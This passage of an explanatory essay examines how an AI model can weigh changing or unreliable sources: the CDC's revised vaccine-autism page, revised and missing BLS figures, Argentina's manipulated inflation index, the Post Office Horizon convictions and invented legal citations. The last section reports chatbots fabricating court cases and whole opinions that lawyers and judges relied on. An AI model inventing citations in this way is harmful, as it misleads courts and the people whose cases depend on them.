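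The same caution applies to the CDC's critics, because the medical societies that oppose the new text largely rely on the same studies. Ten societies therefore don't amount to ten separate findings. The studies are more independent of each other than the societies are, since an error in one country's medical records won't affect another's, but they may still share weaknesses. The CDC objects that the MMR studies are all observational, meaning that researchers compared children whose parents had already decided whether to vaccinate them. Forty such studies are weaker evidence than forty fully independent ones, but much stronger evidence than a single study repeated on forty websites.

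### Signs that a source has changed

Until November 2025, an AI model had good reason to rely on the CDC for information about vaccine safety. To detect that this had changed, it would need to examine how the CDC came to make its new statement.

New research is the most obvious legitimate reason for an agency to reverse its position, but there was little sign of any. The official reviews listed on the page run from 1991 to 2021, and the latest found no new studies of the whooping cough vaccine and autism. The page also cites a large Danish study, which found no increased risk of neurodevelopmental disorders from vaccines containing aluminium. The CDC instead highlights results in the study's supplement, including a higher risk of Asperger's syndrome among children born between 2007 and 2018. Results like this can arise by chance when researchers make many comparisons. With 20 independent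 comparisons at the usual 5 percent threshold and no real effect, the chance of at least one apparently significant result is 64 percent.

The CDC also judges evidence unevenly on the page. It discounts studies that found no link between the MMR vaccine and autism because observational research can't prove causation. Yet it cites a correlation between aluminium in vaccines and rising autism rates as a reason to investigate further, while admitting that correlation doesn't prove causation. It doesn't give similar weight to the much larger body of observational research against a link.

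The agency also did not correct the page after a study it describes was retracted. In that study, newborns who received the hepatitis B vaccine in their first month had three times the risk of autism, as reported by their parents. The journal retracted it in May 2026. Retraction Watch's *Journal retracts study linking hepatitis vaccine to autism* reports that the retraction notice cited fundamental flaws, including a "critically small" number of autism cases (31). Both authors disagreed with the retraction. NOTUS's *The CDC’s Website Still Cites a Retracted Study Linking Vaccines and Autism* reports that HHS edited the page in July but left the study in. In September, the study was still there, with no mention of the retraction.

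A reader can find these signs by comparing the page with the research it cites, but needs news reports to find others. Officials bypassed the specialists who normally reviewed the page, and the person who ordered the change already held the view it expressed. Professional bodies that had agreed with the CDC the week before didn't adopt its new position. The July revision and the decision to keep the heading both came out of negotiations over Senate votes.

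The absence of new evidence is a stronger reason to doubt the new text than the anger of former officials, some of whom had their own disputes with Kennedy. Someone correcting a mistake can usually point to the study that revealed it or the flaw in the old reasoning. Still, none of this proves that the new text is false. A new health secretary could overrule staff who were defending a real mistake, and outside experts might be slow to accept the correction.

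The odds formula also applies to what drives a source. Suppose a model initially assigns a 10 percent probability to the idea that the CDC would now question vaccines regardless of the evidence. Suppose also that all these signs would appear together 80 percent of the time if that were true and 5 percent of the time if it were false. Taking the signs into account raises the odds from 1:9 to 16:9, a probability of 64 percent. With that probability and the earlier figures, the CDC's statement would raise the probability of a link only from 0.1 percent to less than 0.2 percent.

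CBS News found that other health agency pages about vaccines and autism hadn't changed by the following afternoon. A model still has reason to check those pages, because the same officials have the same motive to intervene there. It has little reason to discount the CDC's advice on, say, treating a snake bite because of what happened to this page. The CDC's loss of reliability seems limited to one subject, and it could end if the agency restored its old procedure.

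The discount doesn't apply to what the CDC recommends, which is a constituted fact. If the agency changes the official schedule for the hepatitis B vaccine, a model that still gives the old schedule as current will be wrong, even if the reasons for the change are weak.

A model with no web access whose training ended before the change would still correctly deny a link between vaccines and autism, but it would misreport what the CDC's page says. A model that searched would report the CDC's position correctly, but might then give a worse answer about vaccines.

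### Missing tests of chatbots after the change

Nobody appears to have published a test of how chatbots' answers about vaccines and autism changed after 19 November 2025, so it is unknown whether the chatbots followed the CDC, ignored it or told users about the dispute.

Three related studies tested AI models on health misinformation, but none compared answers from before and after the CDC's reversal. *When Machines Get It Wrong* (2026) gave 28 statements about autism to GPT-4, Claude, Gemini and 178 people in Spain, and found that the models endorsed myths more often than the people did. In *Leveraging Large Language Models to Address Common Vaccination Myths and Misconceptions*, by contrast, every model rejected all eleven myths. HealthDay (2026) describes an audit in which experts judged about half of five chatbots' answers on misinformation-prone health topics to be problematic. The researchers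 collected those answers in February 2025, nine months before the page changed.

An experiment on people suggests what a test might look like. According to CIDRAP News' *Words matter*, people who read the revised CDC text saw more risk in vaccines, and trusted the CDC less, than people who hadn't read it. So the text affected readers even though they partly discounted its source.

Researchers could run a similar experiment on models by asking the same question with the old page in the prompt, with the new page, and with neither. A fourth prompt could include both the new page and a report of how the change came about. If a model used the likelihood ratio sensibly, the new page would make it at most somewhat less confident, and the report would undo most of that effect. Researchers could also paste the CDC's sentence into ten web pages and check whether the model became more confident in the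 sentence with each copy.

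## Official jobs and price figures that are revised, missing or distrusted

Statistical agencies usually change published figures because more data have come in, whereas the CDC reversed its statement about vaccines with little new research to justify the change. The US Bureau of Labor Statistics (BLS), which produces the country's official employment and price figures, revises each month's jobs figure several times. A model that gives one of these figures needs the date the agency published it.

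### How the BLS arrives at a monthly jobs figure

Every month, the BLS asks more than 600,000 workplaces how many people were on their payroll in the pay period that includes the 12th. They account for about a quarter of payroll jobs outside farming. As Decker (2026), in *Measuring Payroll Employment*, explains, the agency takes the workplaces that replied both this month and last, works out how fast their employment grew, and applies that rate to the previous total:

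jobs this month = jobs last month × (matched workplaces' jobs this month / their jobs last month) + forecast for openings and closures

It does this industry by industry, then removes normal seasonal swings such as Christmas hiring. The agency needs the forecast because a new business can't enter the sample for at least a year, and because it can't immediately tell a business that has closed from one that hasn't replied. In 2025, the forecast accounted for more than 70 percent of the private-sector job gains in the monthly reports.

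The headline jobs figure is a small difference between two very large numbers. The United States has about 159 million payroll jobs, so a gain of 139,000 is less than 0.1 percent of the total. The BLS explains in *The Employment Situation* (2025), its report for July 2025, that a monthly change must reach about 136,000 to be statistically significant. A fairly good month may therefore be hard to tell from one with no growth.

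Many employers also reply late. The Congressional Research Service's *Current Employment Survey Monthly Revisions* (2025) reports that in 2024 an average of 60.4 percent of participating employers replied in time for the first estimate, 89 percent for the second and 90.9 percent for the third. These rates exclude businesses that refused to take part or stopped replying long ago. Decker finds that the share of the whole sample that responds has fallen a lot.

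Late replies can change the estimate considerably, even when nobody has made a mistake. Suppose 60 of every 100 participating workplaces reply on time and report 0.1 percent job growth, while another 30 of the same size reply later and report no growth. The first estimate would be a gain of 159,000 jobs, and the next would be about 106,000.

Once a year, the BLS also corrects its total using the tax records that nearly all employers file for unemployment insurance, a process called benchmarking. The agency compares its estimate for March with the count in the tax records, then adjusts each monthly change over the preceding year by about a twelfth of the difference. It publishes the result the following February.

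Decker points out that benchmarking adds no significant new information about how employment moved from month to month. The survey's ups and downs stay in the data permanently, so even the most thoroughly revised figure for a given month is still an estimate.

### How many jobs did the US add in May 2025?

The Bureau of Labor Statistics' *Total nonfarm payroll employment increased by 139,000 in May 2025* (2025) gives the agency's first estimate of that month's job growth in its title. The agency has since published three other estimates for the month, the latest in *The Employment Situation* (2026), its report for January 2026, which included the yearly benchmark revision.

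| Published | Jobs added in May 2025 |
|---|---|
| June 2025 | 139,000 |
| July 2025 | 144,000 |
| August 2025 | 19,000 |
| February 2026 | 13,000 |

Each row is a vintage, the version of a statistic published on a given date. Monthly reports revise only the two previous months, so 13,000 is still the current figure in December 2026.

The job gain for May 2025 will probably change again in February 2027, when the BLS benchmarks its job total for March 2026. The American Action Forum's *Revisions Published With (Thankfully) Little Fanfare* (2026) puts the preliminary correction at minus 79,000. Spread over twelve months, that would lower each month's gain by about 6,600, leaving roughly 6,000 for May 2025 before any change in the seasonal adjustment.

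Some answers are still better than others. It's still true that the BLS reported a gain of 139,000 jobs in June 2025, but anyone who now says the country added 139,000 jobs is giving a figure the agency abandoned long ago. The first estimate wasn't careless. Its margin of error was 136,000 either way, a range of about 3,000 to 275,000 jobs, and the later estimates fall within it. News reports that gave 139,000 without the margin made the figure seem much more certain than it was.

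In December 2026, a careful model might answer, "Employment rose by about 13,000, according to the latest official estimate, from February 2026. The first estimate was 139,000. The margin of error is more than 100,000, so employment may have fallen."

Some questions call for an earlier estimate. If a user asks what the Federal Reserve knew about hiring when it set interest rates in mid-June 2025, the answer is 139,000 jobs, because the later figures didn't exist yet. A model that can't search and whose training ended in July 2025 could honestly answer 144,000 to the original question. But omitting the estimate's date would be careless, since its training data would also have included the fact that the BLS revises these figures.

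### What models remember about revised figures

In *Total Recall?*, Crane, Karra and Soto (2025) tested how well Claude Sonnet 3.5, a 2024 model, remembered American economic statistics without web search. They asked for quarterly figures going back to the 1940s, repeated each question and averaged the answers. The model recalled unemployment and consumer price inflation quite accurately, but did much worse on growth in GDP and industrial production.

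For GDP, the model's answers were a mixture of the first published figure and later revisions, whether the researchers asked for the first figure or the fully revised one. The researchers suggest that much of the text a model learns from doesn't make clear when it was written or which version of the figure it refers to.

A model might average the 139,000 jobs that the BLS first reported for May 2025 with the later revision to 19,000 and answer 79,000, a figure the BLS never published. The answer would be wrong even if every document the model learned from was correct on the day it appeared, because the model would have lost the dates that distinguish the two figures.

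Revisions may partly explain why the model did better on some statistics than others. *Forecasting in the Fog* (2026) finds that revisions to consumer price inflation are negligible, averaging 0.001 percentage points, while those to payroll growth are roughly ten times as large or more. The unemployment rate has no yearly benchmark revision. But GDP growth also varies more than unemployment, which would make it harder to remember even without revisions.

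Crane and colleagues didn't test payroll figures, and newer models may well recall more. A model with web access also doesn't have to rely on memory. ALFRED, an archive run by the Federal Reserve Bank of St. Louis, keeps every published value of many American series with the date it became public. A model could look up there what the BLS had reported by any given day, provided it identified the date as relevant.

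Researchers who test models also have to choose which published version of a figure to count as correct. *LLMs Don't Know What They Know* (2026) uses a set of 2,226 economic, company and policy facts and counts the first published value as correct. This suits its purpose of finding out what a model remembers from a given time. Under the same rule, a model that gave the latest figure for May 2025 would be marked wrong.

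### The dismissal of the BLS commissioner

The August 2025 jobs report cut the estimate of jobs added in May to 19,000 and the estimate for June from 147,000 to 14,000, a combined reduction of 258,000. Hours later, President Trump dismissed the BLS commissioner, Erika McEntarfer, saying that the numbers had been rigged to make him and other Republicans look bad. He offered no evidence, according to *Veteran economist, insider Matsumoto wins Senate approval as BLS commissioner* (Mutikani, 2026).

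William Beach, whom Trump had appointed to the same post in his first term, called the dismissal "totally groundless". He explained that the commissioner doesn't collect the numbers and sees them only after staff have prepared them. Trump's later nominee, Brett Matsumoto, also contradicted the president when he told senators that he didn't believe the data had been fabricated, as the Miami Herald reported.

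The revisions also have an ordinary explanation. Decker found that new seasonal adjustments accounted for less than 10 percent of the difference between first and third estimates in 2025, and changes in the underlying data, such as late replies, accounted for most of the rest. The third estimate of private employment differed from the first by an average of 0.059 percent, or about 80,000 jobs, compared with 0.028 percent between 2015 and 2019.

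Labor Secretary Lori Chavez-DeRemer made a different criticism in September 2025, when the BLS announced a preliminary benchmark correction of minus 911,000 jobs. According to the Washington Examiner's *Payroll job count to be revised down by 911,000, BLS says*, she blamed "outdated methods" and questioned why the agency's leaders hadn't improved them. Her complaint about accuracy has some basis. The final correction lowered the March 2025 total by 0.5 percent before seasonal adjustment, compared with an average of 0.2 percent over the previous ten years. Decker attributes only 14 percent of the private-sector correction to the forecast for openings and closures, which suggests the survey itself has become less accurate.

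But a less accurate survey isn't evidence that anyone manipulated it. Decker still considers the payroll figures high-quality, and notes that since 2004 the yearly revisions to private employment have averaged 0.3 percent, less than half the average revision to GDP.

There is also little sign that the BLS began skewing its figures in the government's favor after McEntarfer was dismissed. In February 2026 it revised its estimate of jobs added during 2025, Trump's first year back in office, from 584,000 down to 181,000. It has also reported job losses in several months since then. The BLS is under pressure to report good news, so by the odds calculation applied to the CDC's page, these figures are strong evidence that it still reports what it finds.

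### Figures the BLS never collected

A 43-day government shutdown in the autumn of 2025 stopped most of the BLS's work. The agency calculates the unemployment rate from a separate survey of households, which it didn't carry out for October. For the first time in its history, there was no unemployment rate for the month. The BLS also couldn't publish monthly inflation rates for October and November, according to Mutikani.

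The BLS could still produce a jobs figure for October because employers keep payroll records and could report them afterwards. In February 2026 it estimated that the number of jobs had fallen by 140,000 in October. Households don't keep similar records of whether they were looking for work in a particular week.

If someone asks for the US unemployment rate in October 2025, the truthful answer is that no official rate exists. An AI system could add that the rate was 4.4 percent in September and 4.5 percent in November, so October's rate was probably close to those. It shouldn't present its own estimate as the official figure.

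Instructions can lead models to fill such gaps. Crane and colleagues asked Claude for figures up to 2027, although its knowledge stopped in 2024, and it supplied forecasts for the missing quarters. They had told it always to produce an answer, so this doesn't show what it would have done without that instruction. But developers and users often give similar instructions, for instance when they ask a model to complete a table.

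The BLS has lost capacity in other ways too. Mutikani reports that the agency collected fewer prices for the Consumer Price Index in 2025 and stopped publishing about 350 indexes of producer prices. Many experienced staff left, and by the start of 2026 more than a third of its senior positions were estimated to be vacant. Most of the jobs it has since advertised are entry-level.

These losses have different effects from manipulation. If an agency cuts a random sample by a fifth, the margin of error grows by about 12 percent, because it depends on the square root of the sample size. The estimates miss by more on average, but they are no more likely to be too high than too low. A model should treat such figures as less certain, without assuming that the truth is worse than the government reports. The estimates can still be biased if the prices an agency stops collecting rise faster or slower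 than the ones it keeps.

The Center on Budget and Policy Priorities, a think tank firmly critical of the administration's budget cuts, argues in *Interference With and Weakening of Statistical Agencies Threaten Nation's Data* that recent actions suggest an effort to politicise federal statistics. The staff losses it documents are better evidence of lost capacity than of interference, though a government could weaken an agency because it dislikes its figures.

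### The agency's position in late 2026

Trump's first choice to replace McEntarfer was E.J. Antoni, an economist at the conservative Heritage Foundation and a critic of the BLS. The White House withdrew his name after several Republican senators refused to meet him, according to Bloomberg Tax's *Trump's BLS Pick to Contend With Leadership Vacuum, Staff Losses*. The Senate confirmed Matsumoto, who had worked at the agency since 2015, by 51 to 47 on 7 August 2026. Erica Groshen, a former commissioner, told Mutikani that his appointment made her much less worried. Matsumoto promised that career staff would approve any change in methods and that the agency would announce it in advance with supporting research.

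Earlier on the day of his confirmation, the BLS had published its largest downward revisions since those that preceded McEntarfer's dismissal. According to CME Group, it cut the job gain for May 2026 from 129,000 to 63,000 and the gain for June from 57,000 to 20,000.

Revisions have since gone in both directions. In *The Employment Situation* (2026) for October, the BLS raised its combined jobs figure for August and September by 84,000. A month later, PBS News' *U.S. hiring stalls as employers cut 6,000 jobs in November* (2026) reported that the agency had lowered the figure for September and October by 78,000. The preliminary benchmark revision for March 2026 was less than a tenth the size of the previous year's. A model that treated every first estimate as too high would have been wrong about August and September.

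The main threat to the agency's independence is a plan to remove job protections from about 50,000 federal employees whom the administration regards as working on policy. Groshen fears that the administration will apply the plan to statisticians, who don't make policy but produce numbers that affect it. The government could then replace them more easily. Applying the plan to them could also make the figures less accurate even if nobody altered them, because employers who distrust the agency may stop answering the payroll survey, which is voluntary in most states.

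There is good evidence that the BLS's figures are less precise than they were and that it has fewer to publish, but so far there is no evidence that politicians have altered them. The dismissal of a commissioner over unwelcome numbers is still a reason to check whether they have.

### Argentina's inflation figures from 2007 to 2015

Argentina's government interfered with INDEC, the national statistics institute. Early in 2007 it removed Graciela Bevacqua, who ran the consumer price index, after officials pressed for confidential details of the shops in the survey. Over the following years, INDEC typically reported inflation of around 10 percent a year, while most private estimates were above 20 percent.

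Argentina's government had a financial motive to understate inflation as well as a political one. It had issued bonds whose value rose with the official price index, so lower inflation figures reduced what it owed.

Differences in annual inflation compound. Over eight years, prices roughly double at 10 percent inflation but rise about sixfold at 25 percent. If the official rate were 10 percent and the true rate 25 percent, a wage that only kept pace with prices would seem to have nearly tripled in buying power. A model that used the official index to calculate real wages would therefore get them badly wrong, even if its arithmetic was correct.

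The economist Alberto Cavallo checked the index against prices that supermarkets posted on their websites. In *Online and official price indexes* (2013), he describes how he used software to record them from October 2007 to March 2011. The software followed the same products over time, so that he could measure how much each one's price had changed. He then averaged the changes within each category of goods and weighted the categories by their importance in household spending:

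inflation = sum of (category's share of spending × average price change in that category)

Cavallo found that inflation measured from supermarkets' online prices in Argentina was nearly three times the official rate. The same method produced indexes close to the official ones in Brazil, Chile, Colombia and Venezuela. That makes it hard to attribute Argentina's gap to the method, for example to supermarkets' online prices rising faster than other prices.

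Supermarkets don't sell some of the things households pay for, such as rent and medical care, so his index couldn't replace a full official one. But those omissions don't explain the gap between his index and INDEC's, which was too large and lasted too long. Some provincial statistics offices also reported much higher inflation than INDEC did.

The government responded by fining several private consultancies in 2011 for publishing independent estimates. Opposition members of Congress, protected by parliamentary immunity, then began announcing an average of private estimates. In February 2013 the International Monetary Fund censured Argentina over the quality of its data. INDEC introduced a new index in 2014, but after a change of government in December 2015 it stopped publishing consumer inflation figures for several months while it rebuilt the index.

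Bevacqua's removal resembles McEntarfer's. Afterwards, Argentina's official figures diverged from independent data and stayed that way. The BLS, by contrast, lowered its jobs total in February 2026 to match employers' tax records, although the president seemed to want the opposite.

### What a model could check

A model with web access could compare an official figure with evidence that the government doesn't control, such as online prices, provincial indexes or wage settlements. The comparison is of little use if the other source depends on the official figure. The payroll company ADP, for example, estimates American private employment from its clients' records, but it adjusts that estimate to government tax data. A large error in those data could affect both ADP's estimate and the official one.

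The size and duration of a discrepancy also help show whether it goes beyond normal error. If an official inflation rate is half a point below an online index for two months, the two may cover different baskets of goods. A gap of more than ten points that lasts for years needs another explanation. A model can check, as Cavallo did, whether the same alternative source agrees with official figures in countries where nobody disputes them.

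A model can't easily make up for checks nobody carried out at the time. Someone has to record prices while shops are charging them, and web archives have preserved only some of the old supermarket pages. For prices in Argentina in 2010, a model depends largely on figures from Cavallo, the provinces and the consultancies that risked fines.

Even a manipulated statistic may contain some information. In *Learning from Potentially Biased Statistics* (2016), Cavallo, Guillermo Cruces and Ricardo Perez-Truglia studied how Argentine households responded to the official inflation figures. Households used the figures but seemed to correct for their bias. If official inflation has consistently been about 12 points too low and then rises from 9 to 11 percent, a reasonable guess is that true inflation has risen from 21 to 23 percent. This method fails if the government changes how much it understates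 inflation.

A model asked about Argentine inflation in those years should therefore normally give an independent estimate, along with the official rate and the reason for doubting it. But a bondholder who wants to know how much the government adjusted a payment on the inflation-linked bonds needs INDEC's official index, however badly it measured prices, because the bonds' terms tied payments to it.

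## Court findings that turned out to be wrong

According to The Independent's *Post Office Horizon scandal may have caused at least 13 suicides*, British courts wrongly convicted around 1,000 sub-postmasters, the people who run local post offices, between 1999 and 2015. In convicting them of crimes such as theft and false accounting, the courts relied on Horizon, an accounting program supplied by Fujitsu, which showed money missing from their branches. Often the losses existed only in the software. These errors didn't require anyone to interfere with the courts, unlike the errors in Argentina's inflation figures, which officials caused by interfering.

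### From a software fault to a conviction

Horizon kept an account of each branch's transactions, which staff compared with the cash they had:

shortfall = cash implied by Horizon's records − cash counted in the branch

A shortfall was the difference between the cash a branch should have held, according to its accounting software, and the cash it actually held. A sub-postmaster taking £10,000 and a software fault adding £10,000 to the expected cash would produce the same shortfall, so no one could tell from the amount alone which had happened.

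The Post Office, a state-owned company, prosecuted many of the sub-postmasters itself. It backed its case with blanket denials that Horizon was faulty or that anyone could change it remotely, according to Solicitors Journal's *The Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Bill will do little*. English prosecutors must disclose evidence that might help the defence. New Law Journal's *Post Office at fault for miscarriage of justice* (2021) reports that the Court of Appeal later criticised "egregious" failures of disclosure and investigation.

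The law made those failures more damaging. Until 2000, anyone who relied on a computer record in court had to show that the computer had been working properly. Courts now presume that a computer worked correctly unless there is evidence that it didn't. Computer Weekly, a trade magazine, reports that the change followed a recommendation from the Law Commission, which advises on legal reform.

This presumption can be rebutted. EWI's *Call for evidence use of evidence generated by software in criminal proceedings* explains that if a defendant shows the software may have been faulty, the side relying on it has to prove that it worked. But the law firm Mayer Brown (2025) points out that the person who must raise the doubt often knows the least about the technology. A sub-postmaster could insist that the total was wrong, but the Post Office and Fujitsu held the technical evidence of faults.

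A court couldn't judge how strongly a Horizon shortfall pointed to theft without knowing how often the software went wrong. Suppose, using invented figures, that there are 10,000 branches, one sub-postmaster in 1,000 steals a large sum, and Horizon always shows the loss. If faults create a similar shortfall in only one of every 100,000 honest branches, theft explains a shortfall about 99 percent of the time. If they create one in every 200 honest branches, there will be 10 thefts and about 50 false shortfalls, so theft explains a shortfall only about 17 percent of the time.

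Other evidence seemed to confirm Horizon's figures but depended on them. *Richard Hawkes & Ors. v Post Office Limited* (Court of Appeal, 2022) notes that some sub-postmasters had pleaded guilty. A guilty plea is usually strong evidence, since few people admit to crimes they didn't commit, but a defendant who expects the court to believe the computer may plead guilty in the hope of a lighter sentence. Such a plea is no further evidence that the computer's figures are right. The number of convictions also added little, because hundreds of them relied on the same program.

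### Overturning the convictions

In 2019, the High Court rejected the Post Office's account of Horizon in a civil case that sub-postmasters had brought. The Criminal Cases Review Commission, an independent body that can send convictions back to the appeal courts, referred 42 cases dating from 2003 to 2013. In *Josephine Hamilton and Others v Post Office Limited* (2021), the Court of Appeal considered whether each prosecution had been an abuse of the court's process and whether each conviction was unsafe. It quashed the convictions in 39 of the 42 cases for abuse of process, according to Middle Temple's *Abuse at the Post Office*. The other three appeals failed because the case against those defendants hadn't depended on Horizon.

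Appeals were slow. Solicitors Journal counts fewer than 100 quashed convictions by early 2024, a little over four years after the High Court's ruling. Parliament then passed the *Post Office (Horizon System) Offences Act 2024*, which quashed every conviction it covered when it came into force on 24 May. A government announcement, *Post Office (Horizon) convictions quashed* (2024), put the number of convictions quashed by the Act in the hundreds. Scotland passed a similar law the following month.

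The Court of Appeal examined each case and could say why a conviction was unsafe. Parliament instead set criteria, such as who had prosecuted and for what offence, and quashed every conviction that met them without looking at the evidence against each person.

### What was true in 2010, 2020 and 2026

Suppose a court convicted a sub-postmistress of theft in 2008 solely because Horizon, the Post Office's accounting software, showed a shortfall, when she had taken nothing. Her conviction is a constituted fact, since the court's ruling made it true, but whether she stole is a found fact, which the court had to work out from the evidence and got wrong.

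| Date of the answer | Was she convicted? | Did she steal? |
|---|---|---|
| 2010 | Yes, in 2008 | The court found that she did, relying on the Post Office's accounting system |
| 2020 | Yes, and the conviction stands | This is in serious doubt, because the High Court has found that Horizon was unreliable |
| 2026 | Yes, but Parliament quashed the conviction in 2024 | There is no good evidence that she did |

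Every answer in the table, including those from 2010, is still true because it attributes the finding to the court and includes what the court relied on. "She stole from the Post Office" was false in all three years, although almost any reader of the public record would have accepted it in 2010. "She is a convicted thief" was half right until 24 May 2024 and has been entirely wrong since.

A model trained on the text available in 2010 would probably have stated that she stole. Its main fault would have been leaving out the words "a court found that". The statement wouldn't have been dishonest, because the model would have believed it, and it wouldn't have been very careless either. The trade press had published sub-postmasters' complaints about Horizon in 2009, but those were weak grounds for doubt compared with a series of criminal convictions. A model that made the same claim in 2026 would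 be careless, because the scandal is now among the best-known miscarriages of justice in British history.

The Post Office's managers are harder to excuse. The Independent reports that, according to the public inquiry, the managers should have known the system was faulty but maintained that it was accurate. That was at least careless, and some of them may have done worse. According to Post Office Scandal's *Post Office Inquiry final report delayed yet again*, the inquiry's final report would not come out before September 2026, and police were waiting for it before recommending charges.

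Parliament quashed the convictions in bulk, so it may have cleared a few people who did take money. But that is no reason for a model to hint that a particular person was guilty. At the higher error rate in the example above, a shortfall on Horizon was five times as likely to come from a software error as from theft.

The Act quashed hundreds of convictions on one day, but officials still had to work out whose they were. The Post Office's *Assistance for appealing convictions* describes the Ministry of Justice as still identifying the convictions that the Act covers. A chatbot that searches for a particular sub-postmistress may therefore find only a local newspaper's report of her trial. The lack of an announcement that her conviction was quashed would be very weak evidence that it still stands. The chatbot would do better to check whether her case meets the Act's criteria.

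An AI system also cannot assume that every subpostmaster's conviction has been quashed. Computer Weekly's *'It beggars belief' as DWP 'drags its heels' over subpostmaster prosecutions reviews* (2026) describes slow progress in reviewing about 100 prosecutions that the government's benefits department brought with the Post Office's support.

### Citations that AI models invented

Horizon's errors came from outside the courts, and language models have since created a similar problem by inventing court decisions. In common-law countries such as Britain and the United States, lawyers support their arguments by citing earlier decisions, and judges usually follow relevant ones from higher courts. A false citation can therefore lead a judge to rely on a decision that no court made.

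The best-known example is *Mata v. Avianca*, in which two New York lawyers filed a brief containing cases that ChatGPT had made up. When the court questioned the cases, the lawyers submitted copies of the opinions, which ChatGPT had also written. Judge P. Kevin Castel fined them $5,000 in June 2023.

Damien Charlotin, a researcher at the business school HEC Paris, keeps a public database of such cases. It held 2,334 by 23 November 2026, according to *Meet the researcher tracking hallucinations in legal filings* (Robert, 2026). About a year earlier, *AI-Faked Cases Become Core Issue Irritating Overworked Judges* (Ochsner) put the total at 712. Most involve people representing themselves, as *How to Check AI's Legal Work Against Real Court Records* (Hicks, 2026) notes, but in the United States about 40 percent involve lawyers.

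Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* database covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on invented material, plus a few where AI use was only alleged. It omits false citations that nobody noticed and most accusations that no court has confirmed. Its total is therefore a poor measure of how often parties rely on invented material.

Robert reports that new cases have fallen during 2026, from 462 in the first quarter to 435 in the second and 376 in the third, with 117 so far in the fourth. Charlotin attributes the decline mainly to better AI models and tools, and doesn't think there are that many cases overall.

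The fall may be smaller than it looks, because some cases are added to the database late. If the quarterly figures cover the whole database, subtracting them from the total leaves 944 cases from before 2026. But Ochsner gave a total of 712 in December, when Charlotin was already finding five or six cases a day, and even a full month at six a day would add only 186. Dozens of older cases must have been added after December, and the counts for the latest quarters will probably grow in the same way.

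### Two federal orders withdrawn in 2025

Judges and their staff have made these mistakes too. On 30 June 2025, Julien Neals, a federal judge in New Jersey, refused to dismiss a shareholder lawsuit against the drug company CorMedix. Three weeks later, a lawyer for the company wrote to him about errors in the opinion. According to ABA Journal's *Federal judge withdraws opinion after lawyer points out fake quotes*, the opinion misstated the outcomes of three real cases, included several quotations that didn't appear in the decisions it cited, and wrongly attributed two statements to the defendants.

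Neals withdrew the opinion the next day. Neals (2025) explained in a letter to the federal courts' administrative office that a law school intern had used ChatGPT for research without permission, and that his chambers had released an early draft by mistake. He issued a new opinion in August that reached the same result.

On 20 July 2025, Judge Henry Wingate issued an order temporarily blocking a Mississippi law against diversity programmes in public schools, then replaced it three days later. Wingate (2025) wrote that a law clerk had used Perplexity to help draft the order and that it had skipped the usual review. According to the Senate Judiciary Committee's *Grassley Releases Judges' Responses Owning Up to AI Use*, the errors in this order and another judge's, which had also skipped the usual review, included misquoted state law and references to people who weren't involved in the case.

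Both judges removed the faulty orders from public view because they didn't want anyone to cite them. Senator Chuck Grassley, the committee's chairman, wanted them restored so that the public could see what the courts had done. In his letter to Neals, Grassley (2025) complained that the new opinion didn't mention the old one. Neals pointed to a footnote acknowledging that he had "inadvertently issued a preliminary draft opinion", but it doesn't mention AI or the errors.

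Removing an order also doesn't remove the copies. The CorMedix lawyer had attached the opinion to his letter, and Wingate's order survives as an exhibit to a motion. A program that collected either copy without the surrounding documents would have a federal judge's ruling with no sign that he had withdrawn it. Leaving the order in place with a clear warning would be safer for such programs, as long as the warning stays attached to the text.

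### How a false citation gains authority

Readers know that a lawyer's brief is paid advocacy, but when a judge adopts a citation from it, they reasonably assume that someone neutral has checked it. In the three weeks before Neals withdrew his opinion, lawyers in another shareholder lawsuit cited it in a filing. Anyone reading that filing would have seen a federal court as the source, with nothing to suggest that the material came from a chatbot. The lawyers agreed to withdraw the reference after their opponents pointed out the errors.

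Judges sometimes sign orders that one side has drafted, which makes it easier for false citations to enter a ruling. In Georgia, a woman asked a court to reopen her divorce, arguing that her husband hadn't tried hard enough to find her before it went ahead. The judge refused in an order that relied on two cases that don't exist, and that the husband's lawyer appears to have drafted. The lawyer defended the order on appeal with a brief in which 11 of the 15 citations were invented or irrelevant. In *Shahid v. Esaam* (2025), the Court of Appeals of Georgia set the order aside and fined the lawyer $2,500.

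In *Hannah Renee Payne v. The State* (2026), a murder case, the Supreme Court of Georgia found nonexistent and misattributed cases in an order refusing Payne a new trial. The prosecutor had written most of the order, and she admitted that she had used AI and hadn't checked the citations. The court suspended her from practising before it for six months and told the trial judge to issue a new order that neither side's lawyers had written.

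When the judge signed the divorce order, the court's refusal of the woman's request became a fact, but the two cases the order cited still didn't exist. A legal rule attributed to a nonexistent case can still become law if a country's highest court adopts it.

Legal databases can spread the error further. Castel had attached one of the made-up opinions, *Varghese v. China Southern Airlines*, to his ruling in *Mata*, with a watermark telling readers not to cite it. UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations* (2026) reports that Westlaw and Lexis, the two main American legal databases, still added its full text and linked its citations, so one fake case led to others. They replaced the text with an image within days.

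Lexis and Westlaw now put warnings on decisions that discuss suspected false citations, and try not to link those citations. In early June 2026, 889 decisions on Lexis and 797 on Westlaw carried one. The correction seems to have worked for lawyers. By Lexis's count, other courts have cited *Mata* 289 times, but only one has cited *Varghese*, and it did so as an example of the danger.

A watermark or warning box might work less well for a language model, because software that extracts text from a web page could drop it and keep the fake opinion. But most documents that mention *Varghese* describe it as fake, so a model trained on them would probably learn that. A false citation that a judge relied on and nobody has noticed is a greater risk, because no other document contradicts it.

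### What a model could borrow from court procedure

Courts rely on the opposing sides, as well as the judge, to find errors. Each side has a reason to look for mistakes in the other's case, and its lawyers can cross-examine the other side's witnesses about what they saw and how they know it. A lawyer whose client had lost found the CorMedix errors by checking the ruling. By contrast, Michael Wilner, a retired judge handling part of a California case, had to catch invented citations himself. According to Ars Technica's *Judge admits nearly being persuaded by AI hallucinations in court filing* (2025), he admitted that they had persuaded him at first and had almost ended up in his order.

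A chatbot usually answers one person, with nobody arguing the other side. A developer could use a second model to challenge each important claim and prompt the first for supporting evidence. This would help with errors that a careful reader could find, but if both models were trained on the same false record, the second may not challenge it. Lawyers opposing the Post Office had the same trouble with its Horizon software. They could cross-examine a Post Office investigator but not the software, and they lacked the evidence that would have shown them what to ask.

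Presumptions are the closest thing courts have to default trust. American appeal courts presume that lower courts have followed the law, as part of a wider presumption that officials act properly. In *Shahid*, the hearing had no transcript, so the appeal court would normally have assumed that the trial judge got the facts right. The woman rebutted that presumption by showing that the two cases cited in the order didn't exist.

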